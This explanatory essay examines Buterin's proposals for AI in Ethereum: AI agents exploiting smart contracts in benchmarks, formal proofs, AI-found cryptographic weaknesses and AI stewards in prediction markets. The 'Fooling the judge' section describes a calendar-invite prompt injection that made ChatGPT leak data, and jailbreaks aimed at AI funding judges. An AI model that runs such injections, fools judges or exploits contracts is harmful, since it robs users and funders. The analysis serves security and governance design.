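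He also suggested that in two years there may be no applications as we know them today. Bots would post offers on the blockchain, and Ben's bot would explain them and judge which were worth accepting. Ben would then find it harder to check the result against what he wanted, because the model would have suggested what he wanted too.

Even an AI that read contracts perfectly would prevent only part of today's theft. LCX cites the security firm Hacken, which traced 88.3 per cent of the $764 million stolen in the second quarter of 2026 to compromised keys, signers and infrastructure, largely because of two attacks linked to North Korea. Everything else, including flaws in contracts, accounted for about $89 million. Better checks when a transaction is signed might stop some of the thefts in the larger group, but not those where the thief already has the key.

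### Finding, exploiting and repairing flaws

Smart contracts are unusually good for testing AI's security skills. Researchers can copy a blockchain as it stood just before a real theft, have an AI agent attack the copy, and measure how much money it steals.

Xiao, Killian and colleagues, in a project with Anthropic, built SCONE-bench from 405 smart contracts that attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. Ten AI models together exploited 207 of them. The models' training data might have included accounts of some of these thefts, so the researchers also tested the models on 34 contracts exploited after that data ended. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together exploited 19 of those, taking $4.6 million in simulated money, 92 per cent of it from two contracts.

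The researchers then ran Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws, and both agents found two flaws. The exploits for these flaws were worth $3,694, and GPT-5's search cost $3,476, for a profit of $109 per flaw. In one contract, the developers forgot to mark a function for estimating rewards as read-only, so everyone who asked for an estimate also received free tokens. The researchers couldn't find a way to contact the developer of the other contract, and a real attacker took about $1,000 from it four days after the agent's discovery.

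OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) describes a test of AI agents that uses contract flaws from 40 earlier audits. In three separate tasks, agents find the flaws, repair them without breaking the contract, and steal the money on a private blockchain. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71.0 per cent on the stealing task, while GPT-5, released about six months earlier, scored 33.3 per cent. Agents did worse at finding flaws, partly because they sometimes stopped after finding one. OpenZeppelin (2026), a company that audits contracts, checked the test's data and found at least four flaws listed as severe that nobody could exploit in practice.

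Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, objected that most of the audits were old enough for the models to have seen them. They collected 22 thefts that happened after mid-February 2026. The best agent found 65 per cent of the flaws, but in 110 attempts no agent completed a profitable attack.

Two months later, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, reported nearly the opposite. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview broke all 12 contracts in an updated SCONE-bench, limited to exploits reported after 1 January 2026, and took $35 million in simulation. A stronger model can't fully explain the difference, because older models also broke some of the 12. Each model had eight tries at each contract. Peng and colleagues also made their agents prepare the tokens for the attack, whereas agents in the original SCONE-bench started with a million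 ether or its equivalent.

The largest of these tests of real thefts is Huang, Jiang and colleagues' *CyberChainBench* (2026), with 541 cases on nine blockchains. The top agent, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5, scored 37.5 per cent at finding flaws, 43.7 per cent at exploiting them and 23.4 per cent at repairing them. Agents doing the exploit task were told which function was faulty and the type of fault, so the higher exploit score doesn't prove that exploiting flaws is easier than finding them. A repair counted only if it blocked the original attack and still let earlier honest transactions through. An agent with Gemini 3.1 Pro blocked 98.9 per cent of attacks, but only 1.1 per cent of its repairs passed both tests, evidently because most of the others blocked honest transactions too.

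| Test | Material | Found | Exploited | Repaired | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCONE-bench, 2025 | 34 thefts after training data ended | – | 56% (three models together) | – | Xiao and colleagues |
| EVMbench, February 2026 | about 120 flaws from audits | 45.6% | 72% | 41.5% | The Decoder |
| Re-test, March 2026 | 22 new thefts | 65% | 0% | – | Peng and colleagues |
| SCONE-bench, May 2026 | 12 new thefts | – | 100% (best of eight tries) | – | Cheng and colleagues |
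| CyberChainBench, June 2026 | 541 thefts, with fewer used for some tasks | 37.5% | 43.7% | 23.4% | Huang and colleagues |

The EVMbench row uses the best score for each task, from The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities*. The Decoder's figure for exploits differs slightly from OpenAI's. Percentages in different rows aren't comparable. All of these models are older than the best ones available in December, which would probably do better at every task.

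### Who gains more?

A scan costs a thief and a developer the same, about $1.22 a contract in the study by Xiao and colleagues, but developers can scan first, before anyone puts money in the contract. This helps small projects most, since a professional audit costs thousands of dollars. However, the best agent that Peng and colleagues tested found only 47.5 per cent of the flaws in EVMbench. At that rate, it would find all three flaws in a contract that had three only about 11 per cent of the time, assuming its chance of finding each was independent.

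Thieves have the advantage with contracts already in use. Only 153 of the 541 contracts in CyberChainBench were designed to let the owner replace the code. Owners of the others could do little more than tell users to leave, or pause the contract if it had a pause function. BeInCrypto's *AI Pipelines Give Attackers Structural Advantage Over Crypto Defenders, Chainalysis Says* describes a thief who took $26 million from a contract that had been on Ethereum since 2021 without published source code. The same address had robbed a smaller project 12 days earlier, and the analysis company Chainalysis concluded that the thief was searching methodically. One specialist told DL News that "audited once" is no longer a serious security model. Developers will have to scan old contracts again with each new generation of AI models.

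Counts of actual thefts don't yet show a surge. Tatum's *How AI is changing Web3 security* cites the security company CertiK, which recorded 344 incidents in the first half of 2026, compared with 345 a year earlier. Losses rose about 28 per cent if the 2025 figure excludes the Safe attack, which hit the exchange Bybit. But Bitcoin News' *AI Smart Contract Exploits* links to a count by the data site DefiLlama of about 70 decentralised finance hacks in the second quarter of 2026, more than in any previous quarter.

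Attackers probably gain more for now, because many old contracts hold money and can't be repaired. Their advantage should shrink as owners or thieves empty those contracts and developers scan new ones before launch. Buterin's optimism about software security therefore fits Ethereum's future contracts better than its existing ones.

### Proofs instead of searches

An agent that finds no flaws in a program may have missed some. Formal verification can rule out a class of flaws. A developer writes a specification, an exact statement of what the program must always or never do. Someone then writes a proof that the program meets the specification, and a small, well-tested proof checker checks every step.

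A function that transfers tokens might read both balances, write the sender's new balance and then write the receiver's. If Alice has 100 tokens, Bob has 50 and she sends him 30, they end up with 70 and 80. The total, which the specification requires to stay the same, is still 150. The developer can test transfers between a thousand pairs of people without finding a problem. But if Alice sends 30 tokens to herself, the function reads her balance as 100 twice, writes 70 and then overwrites it with 130, which creates 30 tokens. A proof must cover every case, including this one, so nobody can complete it until the developer fixes the function.

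Such proofs take experts a long time to write. The proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. Checking a proof is quick, however, and the result doesn't depend on who wrote it. If a language model writes an invalid proof, the checker rejects it and the model tries again. Mistakes waste time but don't make anyone less safe, so users can benefit from the model's work without trusting it. This is much closer to "don't trust; verify" than asking a model whether a contract looks safe.

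The guarantee may still be narrow. A proof might cover only programs that do one thing at a time, on inputs up to a fixed size. It might also rule out only crashes from memory errors, so the program could still give wrong answers.

Buterin wants to use proofs throughout Ethereum. In his October talk he said AI was already helping to find flaws in the protocol and to verify the protocol and the applications built on it. He thinks developers will also have to meet these higher standards, because "GPT-7", "Claude 7" and "DeepSeek 7" will each find any hole they leave. In an interview on 4 November, covered by EconoTimes' *Ethereum Co-Founder Vitalik Buterin Says AI Could Speed Upgrade Work*, he said AI could shorten work on Lean Ethereum, a plan to make the network faster while keeping it secure and decentralised. He thought the work might have taken 20 years without AI, by the standards of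 five years earlier.

### What a proof leaves open

The biggest gap is a wrong specification. The token SafeMoon had a function for destroying tokens, but it didn't check who was using it, so anyone could destroy anyone else's tokens. In March 2023 an attacker used it to make $8.6 million, since destroying other people's tokens can make the remaining ones more valuable. A proof that this function never creates new tokens would have been correct but wouldn't have prevented the attack, because the developers also needed to specify that only a token's owner may destroy it.

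A model can write the specification as well as the proof, but it may then choose a specification that is easy to satisfy. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) likewise notes that a machine-checked mathematical proof remains highly sensitive to the wording of the theorem, and that human experts often have to check that wording. This is still less work than checking everything, since a person can read one page of requirements instead of a thousand lines of code.

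Other gaps lie outside the contract. Price manipulation caused 23 per cent of the thefts in Huang and colleagues' collection. In a typical case, an attacker briefly drives up the price of a token on a small market, and a lending contract that uses this price follows its rules but lends far too much against the token. A developer's proof that every loan has enough backing has to assume that the price is right. A proof about Safe's contracts wouldn't have protected Bybit either, because the thieves changed the web page.

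Buterin wanted a local model to explain to users what a proof does and doesn't guarantee. But the explanation itself isn't proven, so users still have to trust the model. A wallet could avoid some of that reliance by using a short list of standard guarantees, such as "only you can withdraw your deposit", in wording that experts have checked. It would show a guarantee only when a contract comes with a valid proof of it.

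### The mathematics underneath

Proofs about Ethereum's software also assume that nobody can break the cryptography it uses. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reported that researchers using Mythos Preview had seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. They had also found a new attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data with a shared key. Neither result affected systems in use. The day after the report, Willison (2026) quoted a commentary arguing that AI could hardly have gained this ability at a better time, because the world was already replacing its old cryptography and could test the new schemes before relying on them.

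By December the findings did affect systems in use. Halvorsen (2026), in *Buterin Says Ethereum Validator Crypto Is No Longer Comfortably Safe*, summarises what came out in five days:

- On 2 December, three US government bodies, including the National Security Agency, disclosed that American AI companies had told the government of findings that affect some of the cryptography now in use. They saw no immediate and widespread threat, urged faster upgrades and didn't name the algorithms.
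- On 3 December, nine Bitcoin developers said they knew of no concrete attack and had no private information.
- On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI published a joint statement.
- On 6 December, the Ethereum Foundation warned people to treat BN254, a mathematical curve used in zero-knowledge proofs, as insecure. Buterin gave his own assessment the same day.

Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) wrote that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies saw no immediate threat to the public. The findings don't affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency, and the companies support the government's call to adopt these standards faster. They have moved their own adoption up from several years away to the first half of 2027, and earlier for critical systems. They are not publishing their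 methods.

Outsiders therefore have to guess what is broken. Ethereum's validators, the computers that vote on new blocks, use signatures based on a curve called BLS12-381. Buterin wrote that this curve was "maybe within nation-state reach, in any case no longer comfortably safe". According to Halvorsen, he cited unverified "whisper networks". Changing the roadmap on that basis is uncomfortable given his motto, "don't trust; verify", but waiting for a public attack would be worse.

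### Curves, lattices and hashes

In elliptic curve cryptography, a user's software turns a secret number into a point on a curve, and it can publish that point. Calculating the point is easy, but recovering the number from it should take more computing than anyone could do. Designers measure the difficulty in bits, and each bit doubles the work. A common target is 128 bits, or 2¹²⁸ steps. An attack that saved 40 bits would leave 2⁸⁸ steps, about a trillion times fewer. Nobody has published how many bits the new findings save, if they apply to these curves at all.

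The elliptic curves BN254 and BLS12-381 support an operation called a pairing, which lets Ethereum combine thousands of signatures into one and check short zero-knowledge proofs with little computation. Pairings also give attackers another way to attack the curves. In 2016, mathematicians cut the estimated strength of BN254 from about 128 bits to roughly 100. Ordinary Ethereum wallets use a different curve without a practical pairing, which may be why the Foundation still considers them safe.

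If BN254 fails, Tornado Cash users could lose their deposits. They put ether into a common pool and later withdraw it to a new address, using a zero-knowledge proof that they made one of the deposits. Anyone able to forge that proof could withdraw everybody's money. *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak* (Abrams, 2026) reports that the Foundation believes today's computers could carry out such attacks, without quantum machines. *이더리움재단 “BN254 안전하지 않다”…L1은 무사한데 토네이도 캐시 이용자엔 인출 권고* (채, 2026) attributes the warning to Foundation researchers Justin Drake and Antonio Sanso, and lists the privacy systems RAILGUN and Privacy Pools as also needing checks.

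The Foundation advised Tornado Cash users to withdraw over the coming weeks. The four pools held about $444 million, according to CoinLab's *EF warns BN254 is insecure, urges Tornado Cash users to exit* (2026). By the next day users had withdrawn more than 5,000 ether, about $7 million, which was less than 2 per cent of the total. Brooks (2026), in *Ethereum Foundation Warns Tornado Cash Users Over BN254 Risk*, adds that other researchers dispute the evidence and doubt that an attack is practical. Withdrawing still seems sensible. Someone with 100 ether in the pool who puts the chance of theft at 1 per cent has an expected loss of one ether, far more than the usual network fee. However, each withdrawal reduces privacy by making the remaining users easier to identify.

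Breaking BLS12-381 would let an attacker vote in a validator's name. One stolen key would do little harm. The attacker would need keys controlling a third of the ether deposited by validators to stop Ethereum from finalising blocks, and two-thirds to finalise a false history. But in some known attacks on pairings, most of the computation applies to the whole curve, so each further key would take little extra computation rather than a separate nation-state effort.

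Most of NIST's main post-quantum standards use lattices, where the attacker has to find a particular point in a grid with hundreds of dimensions. *AI Could Weaken Ethereum Security as Cryptographic Risks Grow, Vitalik Buterin Warns* (Ishtiaque, 2026) reports that Buterin, too, named lattices as a particular concern in a post of 8 October, but advised people not to rush to move their funds between wallets. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Warns AI May Weaken Some Cryptographic Systems* reports that he called complete breaks unlikely. He expects some systems to need longer keys, which would make them slower, and thinks a severe event would be a single disruption followed by stronger protection. His concern is consistent with the companies' statement, since they say only that their findings leave the standards unaffected.

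He would rather have Ethereum rely on hashes, the one-way fingerprints that also appear in the anonymous payment scheme. In the simplest hash-based signature, Ben prepares to sign a single yes or no by picking two secret numbers and publishing their hashes. He then reveals the first number for yes or the second for no, and anyone can hash it and compare the result with the published hash. A message fingerprint has 256 binary digits, so he needs 256 pairs, and his signature consists of 256 numbers of 32 bytes each, or 8,192 bytes, compared with 96 for a BLS signature. Ben can also use each set of secrets only once. Newer designs are smaller and allow many signatures, but validators can't just add them together as they do now. Ethereum would need another way to keep the data manageable, such as one hash-based proof that thousands of signatures are valid.

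Buterin's proposals don't all rely on the same mathematics:

| Part of the plan | Relies on | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Local models that read code, and formal proofs | No particular cryptography | Not directly affected |
| Users' wallets and agents' payments | Elliptic curve without a practical pairing | The Foundation considers ordinary wallets safe |
| Validators' votes | BLS12-381 | Buterin considers it no longer comfortably safe |
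| Tornado Cash and some other privacy tools | BN254 | The Foundation advises treating it as insecure |
| Anonymous payment for AI models | Hashes and a zero-knowledge proof | Safe only with a proof system that avoids weak curves |
| Evidence from sealed chips | Usually the chipmaker's elliptic-curve signature | Will need replacing |
| Homomorphic encryption | Lattices | Buterin expects AI to help attackers |

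Ethereum's developers can replace a signature scheme before anyone breaks it, after which the old signatures no longer matter. But someone can record encrypted messages now and read them later. Private questions sent to a hosted model over a connection with only the older encryption could be exposed this way when that encryption fails, a risk that running the model at home avoids.

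## AI in prediction markets and collective decisions

Buterin's fourth February proposal applies AI to decisions that many people make together. He thinks several excellent designs for such decisions have not succeeded because they require more attention than people will give.

### Where attention runs out

A prediction market sells shares that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A price of 70 cents means traders collectively put the chance at about 70 per cent. Anyone with better information can profit by trading, which also makes the price more accurate. But traders can rarely make enough money to justify the time that research takes. In his January 2024 essay, which Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 2/19/24* (2024) quotes at length, Buterin listed the usual complaints that the biggest traders are often irrational, that people with the right knowledge won't bother for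 small sums, and that many markets have hardly any traders.

A decision market uses such bets to compare choices. Suppose an online organisation is deciding whether to build a wallet app. It opens one market on how many users it will have in a year if it builds the app, and another on how many it will have if it doesn't. It then picks the option with the higher forecast and refunds all bets in the other market. Buterin has been interested since 2014 in futarchy, the economist Robin Hanson's plan to govern this way, in which people vote on goals and use markets to choose the means. Every proposal needs at least two markets. If a proposal has a 10 per cent chance of being adopted, a trader who studies the effects of adopting it has only a one in ten chance of earning anything from the work.

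In quadratic voting, casting *n* votes on an issue takes *n*² credits. A voter with 100 credits can cast ten votes on one issue or five on each of four. She can show that she cares a great deal about an issue by casting more votes on it, but each vote takes more credits than the last, from one for the first to 19 for the tenth. She also has to work out how much she cares about each issue compared with the others. Reading 40 proposals for 15 minutes each would take her ten hours.

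Combinatorial auctions are harder because people can bid on bundles of items. A bidder might want radio licences for two neighbouring towns but have no use for either alone. Ten licences make 1,023 possible bundles, and 20 make more than a million.

Prediction markets are limited by how few people are willing to research facts, while quadratic voting and auctions are limited by people's patience for working out what they want. An AI can research facts without knowing anything about the person it works for, but it has to know that person's wishes to vote or bid for them.

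### A question worth $50

Hanson also designed a market that works without a crowd. A program running a logarithmic scoring rule is always ready to trade, and it raises the price as people buy. If it has sold *q*₁ "yes" shares and *q*₂ "no" shares, the price of the next sliver of a "yes" share is

*e*^(*q*₁/*b*) / (*e*^(*q*₁/*b*) + *e*^(*q*₂/*b*))

A buyer pays the amount by which her purchase increases *b* × ln(*e*^(*q*₁/*b*) + *e*^(*q*₂/*b*)), where *q*₁ and *q*₂ are the numbers of "yes" and "no" shares sold. The sponsor chooses *b*, which sets the liquidity. With a larger *b*, each purchase moves the price less and an informed trader can earn more. If people buy only "yes" shares and the event happens, the sponsor owes *q*₁ dollars and has collected *b* × ln((*e*^(*q*₁/*b*) + 1)/2). The difference is the sponsor's loss, which never exceeds *b* × ln 2, or about 0.69*b*, however many shares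 people buy.

Suppose the organisation will lose at most $50 to learn whether a contractor will finish the app by June. Then *b* is 50/ln 2, or about 72, and the price starts at 50 cents. A trader whose research correctly puts the chance at 80 per cent can buy 100 "yes" shares for $66.10, which moves the price to 80 cents. She makes $33.90 if the contractor finishes on time and loses $66.10 otherwise, so her average profit is

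0.8 × $33.90 − 0.2 × $66.10 = $13.90

At $50 an hour, that pays for less than 17 minutes of research. Anyone who then does more research and correctly estimates the chance at 85 per cent can expect to earn another 60 cents.

Buterin used the same $50 subsidy as his example. Humans won't care enough to bid, he wrote, but "thousands of AIs will easily swarm all over the question". He put an AI's wages at under $1 an hour, so six minutes of its research would cost at most ten cents. The table gives the smallest subsidy that would cover the research.

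| What the research achieves | Human, one hour at $50 | AI, ten cents |
|---|---|---|
| Moves the price from 50 to 80 cents | $180 | $0.36 |
| Moves the price from 80 to 85 cents | $4,136 | $8.27 |

Buterin's argument is therefore right about research costs. But if 1,000 AIs each spend ten cents competing for the same $13.90, they spend $100 in total and most lose money. With more than about 139 AIs, the average one would make a loss. For thousands to take part, each would have to spend only around a cent, which may soon be possible if prices keep falling at the rate Epoch AI reports. Buterin expected the larger reward to come from building an AI that predicts well in general, which he thought could be worth millions.

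Cheaper AI analysis also doesn't reduce the cost of locking up money in a trade. Moving the price from 80 to 85 cents takes $20.75. Even if the analysis were free, the trade wouldn't be worthwhile if the market took a year to resolve and the trader could otherwise earn 5 per cent interest. She would give up $1.04 in interest for an expected profit of 60 cents.

Small markets therefore suit questions with quick answers. Buterin suggested asking whether a social media post breaks the site's rules, whether an account really belongs to Elon Musk, or whether an application is a scam. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, imagined a "search engine for the future" where a user pays 0.01 ether, now about $14, and competing bots answer within seconds. A moderator AI would settle the bets later. He thought the main advantage over a single AI forecaster would be that users could trust the answers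 without relying on one company's claims about its accuracy.

### The engine and the steering wheel

Many decisions never get a clear answer, so nobody can settle a bet on them. Buterin's essay *AI as the engine, humans as the steering wheel* (2025) offers a way to make these decisions. Anyone can enter an AI, the AIs answer every question, and people answer a small sample. The AIs that best match the people's answers on the sample decide the rest. The entrants don't know which questions are in the sample, so they have to try to answer all of them well.

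Deep Funding, a 2025 pilot, used this design to divide money among about 4,300 open-source software projects that Ethereum depends on. Buterin committed over $170,000. Between 50 and 70 jurors judged which of two projects mattered more to a third, and by how much. The entrants proposed a weight for every link between projects, and the organisers blended the most accurate entries to set the payments. Another $30,000 went to the entrants as prizes, in proportion to each one's share of the blend.

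The sample can be small. Suppose one AI would agree with the jurors 80 per cent of the time and another 70 per cent. A hundred checks would identify the better one about 19 times in 20, and 20 checks would do so about three times in four. The design is attractive because these figures are the same whether the AIs have 1,000 questions to answer or a million.

But random checks are poor at catching a rare lie. An entrant could judge 4,299 projects honestly and exaggerate the importance of its own. If jurors checked 100 projects chosen at random, they would miss that one about 98 per cent of the time. Blending limits the damage, since an entry that makes up 30 per cent of the blend can add only 30 per cent of its exaggeration to the result. Jurors could also start with the projects due to receive the most money.

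In February 2026, Buterin proposed personal AI "stewards" for members of decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs). The stewards would vote for their owners on routine matters and flag only key issues (CoinDesk, 2026). If a member spent 15 minutes reading each proposal, a steward that flagged only ten of 200 proposals a year would cut her reading time from 50 hours to two and a half.

AI also makes it easy to flood an organisation with worthless proposals. Buterin suggested running a prediction market on each one, where agents bet on whether members will accept it. Members could then skip those with a low price. This would save their attention, but they could miss a good proposal from an unknown author, because the agents bet on its popularity rather than its merit.

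Some decisions, such as those about job applications or legal disputes, depend on secrets that an organisation can't show to thousands of voters. Buterin (2026), in *AI With Us, Not Without Us*, described an "LLM shadow" of each voter that would read the secret material inside a sealed computation and be unable to leak anything except its decision. One yes-or-no vote reveals little about the material, but 20 can carry enough information to pick out one name from a million, so an organisation would need to limit how many questions people could ask the shadows about the same file.

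### AI against expert forecasters

All the market designs need AIs that forecast well, and the evidence on whether AIs can do so has changed quickly. Since 2024, the forecasting site Metaculus has run contests between a team of the best AI bots and a team of its Pro Forecasters, who have excellent records. In the scores below, zero means a draw and a negative number means the humans won.

| Tournament | Bots' average score per question |
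|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, is the latest of these. If the teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the summer's about 93 per cent of the time. The best individual humans still have an edge, since four of the ten Pros beat every bot. In the spring, Metaculus found that nine of ten did. The Pros also did better on 64 per cent of the spring questions, but the bots tended to win by larger margins.

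ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AIs with superforecasters, people whom earlier research identified as unusually accurate forecasters. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically level with them. On questions taken from prediction markets, a system from Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast, the first time the institute had seen an AI do so.

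The superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, on different questions, so the institute has to adjust for difficulty. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* objects that AI developers now know the sources of the automatically generated questions, while the humans had to answer without that knowledge and with very little time. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has an interest in the result, but its objections are fair. The Metaculus results support the same conclusion, and the objections don't apply to them because people and bots answered the same new questions in the same months.

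In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) withdrew the view he had held a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. In August, AI agents held five of the top ten places in the Summer Metaculus Cup, including first. De Neufville works with one of the companies that make these agents.

### AI in real markets

An AI can forecast as well as an expert without improving a market, because the price already combines what many traders know. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes an AI system that its developers tested on 1,610 questions from busy prediction markets. The AI's forecasts were slightly less accurate than the market price, but a blend of the two was more accurate than the price alone. So an AI's forecasts can add useful information to the market price even when they are less accurate overall.

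People can still beat busy markets too. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compares forecasts for 16 US Senate races on the day before the election. It uses the Brier score, the average squared gap between a forecast and what happened, so lower is better. The superforecasters scored 0.086 and the prediction market Polymarket 0.101, assuming that the Democrat won an undecided race in Alaska, and they would still have been ahead if she lost. But the races weren't independent. The superforecasters gave Democrats a higher chance than Polymarket did in several states, and it was a very good year for Democrats, so one correct hunch about the national mood could explain much of their lead.

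AI traders' profits are harder to judge. In early 2024, most bots on the play-money site Manifold merely bought when a price fell low enough or exploited price differences between nearly identical markets. Success stories from real-money markets are little help either. If a trader announces that an AI turned $35 into $2 million in seven months, that doesn't show what a typical AI trader earns, because traders who lose their $35 seldom announce it.

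Decision markets need conditional forecasts, which are harder to make. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional questions, such as how a Democratic victory would change the chance of a stock market crash, among the things that researchers still have to test AIs on. Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead people who use it to make a decision. In 2024, forecasters gave the Democrats better odds if Joe Biden was still their candidate on election day than if he wasn't. Alexander pointed out that this didn't make keeping him good advice, because the party was more likely to replace him if things were already going badly. A market on the wallet app could mislead in the same way if the organisation would build the app only in a year when it was growing anyway. More traders wouldn't correct this, because the price would accurately forecast what happens when the app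 is built, not what the app causes. The organisation could choose at random in a few cases and settle the bets only on those, but few members will let chance decide whether to spend their money.

Stewards have no track record comparable to the forecasters'. Events eventually show whether a forecast was right, but an owner can check whether a vote matched what she wanted only by reading the proposals herself, which is the work she hoped to avoid. Deep Funding is probably the closest thing to a trial of delegated judgement, but its scoring measures how well AIs predict jurors' decisions, not whether the money went to the right projects.

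### When the AIs make the same mistake

A crowd of forecasters is accurate partly because its members' errors cancel out. Buterin worries that AIs won't provide this benefit. In his March 2026 talk he complained that developers train models on the same data and on each other's outputs, leaving at most about 20 models that "really are more like three".

The arithmetic supports him. If the errors of *n* equally good forecasters have a pairwise correlation of *r*, their average is only as accurate as that of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent forecasters. When *r* is about 0.3, 20 models are as accurate as three independent ones and 1,000 models are as accurate as only 3.3, so a swarm of thousands is barely more accurate than a few dozen.

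Metaculus found a related limit in its spring tournament, where the best bot scored −4.51 by itself and teams of two to ten scored around −2, but larger teams did worse. In the summer, Wilson found that a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. Poor forecasts probably lowered the score more than correlated forecasts did, since the team gave weak and strong bots equal weight. Letting AIs bet in a market instead of vote would work better, because weak bots would lose their money and therefore their influence.

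Stewards vote on their owners' behalf. Suppose 55 per cent of 1,001 members would favour a proposal if they read it, and each steward misjudges its owner 10 per cent of the time. If the stewards err independently, the proposal gets about 54 per cent of the vote and almost certainly passes. If they all run the same model and a misleading summary causes them all to err together 10 per cent of the time, the members get the wrong result 10 per cent of the time. Members could reduce this risk by choosing different models, although by Buterin's count few models are truly different.

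### Fooling the judge

Correlated errors are more dangerous when somebody causes them deliberately. In September 2025 a security researcher, Eito Miyamura, showed that hidden commands in a calendar invitation could trick ChatGPT into revealing private data. Buterin responded that this was why "naive 'AI governance'" was a bad idea. If an AI hands out funding, he wrote in a post that The Daily Hodl (2025) quotes, people will put "a jailbreak plus 'gimme all the money'" wherever they can. (A jailbreak is text that gets a model to ignore its rules.)

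CoinDesk's *Vitalik Buterin Says Developers Should 'Tread Carefully' Mixing Crypto and AI* (2024) quotes his observation that in cryptography only open source is truly secure, whereas opening an AI model, or even its training data, "greatly increases its vulnerability" to attack. People relying on a secret AI judge would therefore have to trust its owner, but making the model public would let attackers practise fooling it.

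Applicants are much more likely to fool an AI judge if they can practise on it first. Suppose one in every 1,000 slight rewordings of a grant application would fool the judge. An applicant who can send five versions to a closed model has a 0.5 per cent chance of success. If the model is open, she can try 5,000 versions at home, perhaps for a cent each, and has a 99.3 per cent chance of finding one that works. She then submits only that one, so nobody sees the failures.

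In 2025, Buterin suggested an alternative he calls info finance. Anyone can contribute a model to an open market or challenge a model's answers, and a human jury evaluates some of the answers. An attacker would then have to fool many models at once, and the owner of a model that wasn't fooled could profit by challenging the others. Human jurors also don't fall for the same tricks as models. This is an improvement on a single judge, but similar models often fall for similar attacks, and the jury can check only a few answers.

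Buterin's small markets could reintroduce the problem, because AIs would also settle any dispute over a bet that nobody escalated to people. If the bettors and judges run similar models, bettors do best by predicting the judges' rulings, including the mistaken ones. If a scam application fooled both, the market would price it as almost certainly legitimate, the bets would settle quickly, and nobody would have a reason to escalate unless a person noticed the scam.

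### Money and votes

Many DAOs give members one vote per token. The Defiant reports Buterin's longstanding objection that the rich tend to dominate such votes. Stewards would reduce this problem where low turnout causes it. Suppose one investor owns 15 per cent of the tokens and always votes, while the owners of only a tenth of the other tokens vote. The investor then casts 64 per cent of the votes and always wins. If stewards raised turnout among the other tokens to 80 per cent, the investor's share of the votes cast would fall to 18 per cent.

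This may be the best argument for stewards, but they can't help when a few people own most of the tokens. Quadratic voting would help, provided each person has only one account. A voter with 100 credits can cast ten votes, or 100 by spreading the credits over 100 fake accounts. AI makes such accounts easier to run and harder to spot. Buterin's zero-knowledge proofs of citizenship could let a voter show that she is one real person without revealing her identity, though they would exclude people who lack the required documents.

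Rich people can also try to manipulate a market price by trading. In the $50 market, somebody who pushes the price from a correct 80 cents down to 50 cents loses $13.90 on average, and an AI that pushes it back earns the same amount. Fast AI traders make manipulation expensive if the manipulator has to keep repeating it. But if the final price decides a $10,000 contract, a $14 loss on a last-second trade is small compared with what the manipulator could gain. The organisation can average the price over several days or close the market at a random moment, and it shouldn't let a $50 market alone decide a $10,000 question.

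### Whose judgement?

In February Buterin wrote about scaling human judgement, but if a member's AI steward handles 190 of 200 proposals, she uses her own judgement on only ten. The steward also chooses which ten, and it might treat a dull change to the voting rules as routine even though that change could matter more than all the other proposals.

Buterin discussed the risks of over-relying on AI in May, in *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026). In his March talk, he said that people want agency and not just things to consume, and that AI should be "a bicycle for the mind" rather than a car in which the passenger goes to sleep. A steward is closer to the car unless its owner keeps directing it. A steward also seems to lengthen the feedback distance that he complained about two days before CoinDesk reported the steward idea.

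The spot-checks Buterin proposes are a partial remedy. The owner could pick ten of her steward's votes at random each year, read the proposals and see whether she agrees. If the steward misjudges what she wants 10 per cent of the time, she has a 65 per cent chance of catching at least one mistake. This would add two and a half hours of reading, for a total of five hours instead of 50. She should decide how she would vote before looking at the steward's choice, because a well-written explanation might persuade her that she had wanted that result all along.

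An organisation can avoid much of this difficulty by using AI to forecast what a proposal would do and leaving the vote to people. Members would read a one-page forecast from competing AIs instead of a 40-page proposal, and decide whether they liked the expected result. This would save members less time than a steward would, and those who ignore votes today might ignore the forecasts too. But it relies on forecasting ability, which AIs have demonstrated in public tournaments.
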